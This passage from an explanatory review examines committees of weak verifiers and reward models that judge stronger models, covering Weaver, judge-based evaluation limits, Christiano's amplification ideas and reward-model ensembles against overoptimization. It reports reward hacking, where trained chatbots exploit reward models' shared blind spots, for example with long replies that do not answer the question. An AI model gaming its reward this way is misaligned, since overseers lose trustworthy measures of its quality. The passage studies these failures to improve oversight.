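| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: agreement of two supervisors | – | −1.3 to +2.0 |
| Sang and colleagues: one supervisor with background information | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues: trust filter on one supervisor | – | +1.0 to +6.2 |

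Some of the baselines are harder to beat than others. Cui and colleagues compared their committees with the best of five students, chosen by test accuracy, which slightly favours the single supervisor. Agrawal and colleagues used only the first member as the baseline. Sang and colleagues compared the bagged committee with one separately trained model and did not report how accurate the committee's best member was.

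The committees also used more computing power than the single supervisors. Agrawal and colleagues note that training time and the computation needed to produce labels both grow in proportion to the number of supervisors. A developer could use the same resources for one larger supervisor. In Sang and colleagues' experiment, using 17 copies of GPT-2 small did not improve the XL student's score, but replacing GPT-2 small with a single GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters, raised it from 68.2% to 73.0%.

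Several small supervisors can be more accurate than one larger one. On the random splits, Agrawal and colleagues' committee of 3B models was 1.0 to 1.7 points more accurate than a single 7B model trained on the same correct labels. When the supervisors are people, a more capable one may not exist, in which case the developer can only add reviewers or make better use of those available.

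## Committees that score or choose among a stronger model's answers

Scoring or choosing among a stronger model's finished answers is in some ways easier for a committee than labelling. Checking an answer can take less skill than producing it, and the committee only has to rank answers to the same question. But a student trained on a committee's labels may not learn all of the committee's mistakes, and here there is no such student. If the committee overrates some kind of bad answer, picking the top-scoring answer from a large pool favours such answers, and training the model on the scores teaches it to write more of them.

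### Weaver's 33 verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some are reward models, which score each answer numerically, and the others are language models prompted to mark it right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generated 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver then chose one answer per question in four steps.

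1. It rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, because the verifiers use different scales.
2. It turns each score into a vote of right or wrong by comparing it with a threshold.
3. It drops verifiers that approve almost everything or almost nothing, unless the answers themselves are that lopsided. If between 20% and 80% of answers are right, for example, it drops any verifier whose approval rate lies outside that range.
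4. It fits a label model, which infers the verifiers' accuracies from how often they agree, and picks the answer with the highest estimated probability of being right.

The label model assumes that the verifiers' votes are conditionally independent. Weaver also needs correct answers for about 1% of the questions, or five to ten per dataset, to estimate what share of the sampled answers are right and to set the thresholds. Since each question has 100 sampled answers, these questions provide 500 to 1,000 labelled examples per dataset.

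| Method | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Reward model with the best public ranking | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Equal average of ten top-ranked reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Perfect selection falls short of 100% because on some questions none of the 100 answers is right. Weaver closed 82% of the accuracy gap between taking the first answer and selecting perfectly, while averaging ten good reward models with equal weights barely improved on taking the first answer.

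The reward model in the table led a public ranking, but it may not be the best verifier for these questions. In a fairer test of the second standard, Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers one by one, starting with the most accurate. The committee beat that first verifier by up to 8.5 points, with smaller gains from each further member. This is a much better result than that of Kohli's panel of judges.

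One reason may be that the verifiers were unusually different from one another. Their scores had an average correlation of only about 0.03. Even two independent verifiers that are each right 70% of the time would have a correlation of 0.16 on an even mix of right and wrong answers, because both tend to be right. The lower correlation therefore suggests that many of the verifiers were individually poor but shared few mistakes, which are the conditions in which a committee gains most.

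#### How much the labels and the filter matter

Removing the filter lowered Weaver's average from 85.2% to 79.4% in one comparison. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Weaver scored 79.0%. With thresholds set from labelled data, it scored 84.5% when 1% of the questions had labels and 87.5% when 5% did. More labels brought no further gain. A second table in the paper also gives 87.5% for 1%, so the exact number of labels needed is unclear.

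The label model worked well with so few labels. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead learned the verifiers' weights directly from 1% of the correct labels, accuracy was about 20% lower than when they used all of the labels.

"Weak" in the paper's title means imperfect, and the largest verifiers were about the same size as the model they judged. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and the verifiers had at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer and 97.4% for perfect selection. This smaller committee fell 27 points short of perfect selection, compared with four points for the larger committee.

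Weaver also had trouble on a set of competition mathematics problems for which few sampled answers were right. Suppose a committee approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and only one answer in 100 is right. Out of every 100 answers, it approves on average 0.9 right ones and 9.9 wrong ones, so an approved answer has only about an 8% chance of being right. A committee that looks accurate on ordinary questions can therefore approve mostly wrong answers on questions the stronger model rarely solves.

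### Whether a good answer is present and whether it is recognizable

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage and identifiability as separate conditions. *Coverage* means the pool of answers contains a good one, and *identifiability* means the available evidence distinguishes it from the bad ones. Sampling more answers improves only coverage.

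One proof uses a task with M possible answers, exactly one of which is bad. The model picks among them at random. If M is 100, 99% of its answers are good, but no number of samples reveals which answer is bad. A selector needs other evidence, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer who understands the task.

That evidence can be weak. Suppose that a judge compares a good answer with a bad one and prefers the good one with probability ½ + σ, where σ is the judge's edge. The developer repeats the comparison r times and takes the majority verdict. On average a share ½ + σ of the verdicts are right, so the majority is wrong only if the actual share falls short of this by at least σ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, gives

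$$\Pr(\text{majority prefers the bad answer})\le e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

This is the bound on AdaBoost's training error, with comparisons in place of rounds. It again takes 231 comparisons to bring the bound below 1% with an edge of 0.1, but only 15 with an edge of 0.4.

With k answers in the pool, every good answer has to beat every bad one. The developer can first have m critics look at each answer alone and discard any answer that a critic rejects. If critics never reject a good answer, and each rejects a bad one with probability at least β, then

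$$\text{error}\le\Pr(\text{no good answer in the pool})+k^2(1-\beta)^m e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

With eight answers, no critics and an edge of 0.1, each pair now requires 439 comparisons. Critics that sometimes reject good answers add another term, which grows with the number of critics.

#### What the bound assumes

Repeated comparisons of the same two answers must be independent, and for every pair of a good and a bad answer, the judge must be more likely than not to choose the good one. This is stricter than the weak-learning condition, which allows a different classifier for each weighting of the examples.

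Rerunning one model with fresh random sampling gives independent verdicts on a given pair of answers. But if the model prefers the worse answer in that pair 60% of the time, a majority of 15 verdicts will prefer it 79% of the time. A committee of different models might favor the better answer on more pairs, but its members' verdicts may then share errors. Dietrich found this conflict between competence and independence in the jury theorem.

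Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that making more than three comparisons per pair did not improve selection on software repair tasks. One comparison per pair led to a correct choice on 75.5% of tasks, three or five on 76.2%, and fifteen on 75.9%. Perfect selection would have reached 79.0%. If the judge had been more likely than not to pick the better answer in every pair, accuracy should have kept rising towards that figure with more comparisons.

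#### Results on software repair and other tasks

The software-repair experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems graded by hidden tests. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of them. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0% of the problems. Using critics and comparisons, also run with GPT-5.4 nano, to choose among the eight raised the solve rate from 67.0% to 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible gain.

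The eight attempts were right 68.4% of the time on average, so choosing among them raised accuracy by about 8 points. For 89% of the problems that the system still failed, none of the eight attempts was correct. Doubling the pool to 16 attempts raised the accuracy of perfect selection only to 79.2%.

In this experiment a model judged its own work, so the judge was no weaker than the author. The mathematics experiment comes closer to weak supervision, because Qwen3-1.7B judged answers from the larger Qwen2.5-3B. But the judge is from a newer generation and may be better at mathematics. The table compares repeated judging with a simple rule for each task.

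| Task and author of the answers | One attempt | Simple rule | Repeated judging | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 58.6% (most common answer) | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1% | 66.9% (most common answer) | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| Programming, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2% | 75.2% (public tests) | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| Software repair, Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% (most typical attempt) | 61.0% | 74.8% |
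| Planning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.5% | 99.0% (plan checker) | 99.0% | – |
| Sentences with required words, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80.5% | 80.5% (most common answer) | 73.0% | – |

Repeated judging failed in different ways in the last four rows. On programming, it did no better than running the public tests. On Gemma's software repairs, it did worse than either choosing the attempt most similar to the others or choosing the shortest attempt, which scored 62.8%. On planning problems, a simple program that checks plans did equally well with far less computation.

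In the last row, where the task was to write a sentence containing certain words, comparing answers gave worse results than taking the first one. Critics that judged one sentence at a time did not lower the score, which was 80.7%, but comparisons between sentences reduced it to 72.7%. The judges evidently preferred sentences for qualities other than containing all the required words, and the majority of their comparisons determined which sentence was chosen.

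On school mathematics, critics often gave the top score to more than one answer. This happened on 56% of questions when the pool had two answers and on 93% when it had eight. Comparisons still recovered 77% to 80% of the possible gain as the pool grew. A committee that can only approve or reject answers may therefore gain little from a large pool.

Giving the judges more information helped, even though adding votes did not. On one fixed pool of software repairs, judges who saw only the proposed change had an edge of 0.04, and the system solved 67.0% of the problems. When the judges also had access to the rest of the code, their edge rose to 0.09 and the system solved 69.6%. Sang and colleagues also found that background information helped their students more than extra votes did.

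### How many correct labels a judge can save

A developer may also want a committee to measure how often a stronger model is right. The committee's marks alone can be badly misleading, even about which of two models is better. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Two models are also right on those 80, and of the other 20, the first gets 5 right and the second gets 15. Their true scores are therefore 85% and 95%. Graded against the judge's answers, the first model scores 95%, because it repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes, and the second scores 85%, because it repeats only 5.

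Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that such a reversal always happens when a judge grades yes-or-no questions and the models get right every question the judge would get right. They then examine how well a few correct labels can make up for the judge's errors. In the standard method, the judge marks many answers, and the labelled ones are used to estimate how lenient or harsh it is. If the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers, but its approval rate on a labelled sample is 5 percentage points too high, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 75%.

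The correction is unbiased, but its precision depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the correct ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind can make n correct labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many answers the judge marks. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. At best, then, the judge halves the number of correct labels needed.

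The reduction in labels is often smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge marks both right and wrong answers correctly 85% of the time. Then ρ² is 0.26, so 743 correct labels plus the judge's marks are as useful as 1,000 correct labels alone. A judge who approves every answer would agree with the correct labels 90% of the time but would not reduce the number needed. When most answers are right, high agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge is useful.

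In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, yes-or-no marks saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty increased the savings somewhat, but they were still limited to half the labels for models at or near the judge's own level.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers a majority vote of crowdworkers whenever the vote is less accurate than the model. A committee whose combined marks are more accurate than the model's answers can exceed the limit, but only slightly at first. If its marks contain half as many mistakes as the model's answers, it can at best cut the number of labels to a quarter. Larger reductions are possible where judging is much easier than answering, or where the developer has plenty of data to train a specialized judge.

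### Random failures and inputs that mislead everyone

The analysis so far assumes that bad answers arise by accident. But when a developer selects or trains for high scores, the process also favors answers that score well only because the committee is wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described these two kinds of failure separately in 2016.

*Reliability amplification* means combining agents that occasionally fail at random into a group that fails less often. In Christiano's scheme, three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals to approve. If each fails independently 1% of the time, two or more fail together only 0.03% of the time. When just one fails, the other two can outvote it if they can recognize a good proposal. Christiano describes a case where they can't, in which there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents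 who chose good answers can't tell that each other's answers are good. The group then still fails 1% of the time. The same obstacle appears in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' proof.

*Security amplification* means making a group harder to mislead than its members are. In a later post, *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano explains why voting is not enough for this, using the example of a group made of copies of one person. If one copy misbehaves at random on one day in a million, the others will almost certainly behave well that day. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will also persuade the other copies if they see it.

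Christiano's proposed remedy was to divide a question into pieces so small that no copy ever reads enough to be misled. Security would then depend on how many random questions someone would have to try before finding a harmful one. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions would contain none that misled a careful, well-briefed person, but unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰. Dividing up the work also makes some tasks harder to do well. For example, people cannot translate a sentence well without reading all of it. Christiano later added that dividing work this way could not provide security by itself.

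#### What a search does to a rare error

Suppose a committee has a *blind spot*, a kind of bad output that it scores above any good one, and the stronger model produces such an output once in 1,000 answers. If the developer uses a single answer, the chance of a bad one from this source is 0.1%. If the developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one falls in the blind spot is

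$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%$$

and the committee will choose it whenever it appears. The table compares a blind spot that all three members share with separate blind spots of the same size. With separate blind spots, the chance is that at least one answer misleads two members at once.

| Answers sampled | Three members share the blind spot | Members have independent blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
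| 100 | 9.5% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 3% |

A test on randomly chosen answers could easily miss this problem, because the committee makes the error on only one answer in 1,000. But a search selects the top-scoring answers, and the error rate among those can be hundreds of times higher.

Sampling many answers does not always go wrong. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested pools of up to 1,024 answers, and Weaver kept improving with larger pools after other methods had levelled off. The questions had definite answers, and the model answering them had not been trained to please the verifiers. The danger is greater in training, where the model can learn to produce outputs that exploit the verifiers' blind spots far more often than once in 1,000 answers.

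### Reward models under optimization

Reward models are the best-studied case, because developers routinely train chatbots to score well on them. In the resulting failure, which researchers call *reward hacking* or *overoptimization*, the chatbot's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality levels off and then falls.

In late 2023 two groups tested whether a committee of reward models prevents this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) replaced human judgement with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled the data for five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five trained on the same examples and differed only in their random seeds, which set the final layer's starting values and the order of the examples. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels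 to imitate disagreement among people.

They then optimized against the committee in two ways. *Best-of-n* samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and they used n as high as 12,500. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write higher-scoring answers.

The committee nearly always did better than a single reward model. Under best-of-n, final quality was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The baseline for these figures is the average of the five individual reward models, so they don't show whether the committee beat its best member.

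Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using data from human raters. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For example, the smallest models averaged 65.8% on one summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

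The reward models disagreed much more when choosing among new answers. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Training a chatbot on one reward model increased the disagreement further, because the chatbot learned that model's particular preferences. Reward models with equal accuracy on a test set could therefore reward different behaviour.

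Committees could use those disagreements, and they did better than individual reward models. But they did not stop reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors. Summaries became too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when it was overall quality. Chatbots trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

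*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theory that covers both results, for a chatbot trained on the combined scores of n reward models. If the reward models are unbiased, the chatbot's expected true reward approaches the best achievable level at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves the bound on the shortfall. If the reward models share flawed preferences, those preferences limit the true reward, and adding more models with the same flaws does not raise the limit.

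### Reducing the damage

#### More varied members

Developers can look for reward models that make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that committees whose members came from separate pretraining runs performed better than committees whose members shared one run and differed only in fine-tuning. Reward models from the same run tended to overrate the answers the others chose. Larger models had this problem too.

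Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and it still did not remove the shared errors. All five runs used the same kind of model and the same body of text, and all the reward models then learned from the same human ratings. If the raters favour long answers, changing the random seed will not remove that bias.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves computation by giving one reward model three separate output layers, or heads. In its experiments, this did about as well as three complete reward models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. The approach doesn't add variety, however, because the heads share nearly everything else, and an error in the shared part would affect all of them.

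#### Cautious scoring

A committee can also distrust answers on which its members disagree. Coste and colleagues compared the plain average with two cautious rules. One uses the lowest score that any member gives. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{score}=\text{average}-\lambda\cdot\text{variance}$$

The invented scores below, with λ = 0.5, show when caution helps.

| Rule | Good answer (2, 3, 3, 3, 4) | Bad answer that misleads one member (1, 1, 1, 1, 16) | Bad answer that misleads all (4, 4, 4, 4, 4) |
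|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average minus penalty | 2.8 | −14 | 4 |

The plain average scores the bad answer in the middle column above the good one, because one member's extreme score outweighs the rest. Both cautious rules score it below the good one. But all three rules score the bad answer in the last column above the good one, because the members agree on it, which leaves no disagreement to penalize.

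In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 samples and noisy labels. The plain average did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

Researchers have not settled which cautious rule for combining scores works best. Taking the lowest score worked well for Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. A very cautious rule can also reject good answers that only one member underrates.

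#### Limits on the search

The remaining option is to optimize less. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, which grows as the model's behaviour moves away from where it started. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced the final model's quality. With a cautious committee, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced quality, so they could optimize the model further before it got worse.

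A KL penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of answers it already gave, where the reward models may make fewer errors. It does not correct the reward models themselves. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the penalty and the committee complemented each other, but errors that the reward models shared still appeared when both were used.

For best-of-n, the corresponding limit is on the number of samples, and a low limit may lose few correct answers. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' software-repair experiment, going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of problems with a correct attempt by 0.2 percentage points. If one attempt in 1,000 contained an error that all the judges miss, the same increase would raise the chance of getting at least one such attempt from 0.8% to 1.6%, and a developer would lose more from those errors than the extra attempts could gain.
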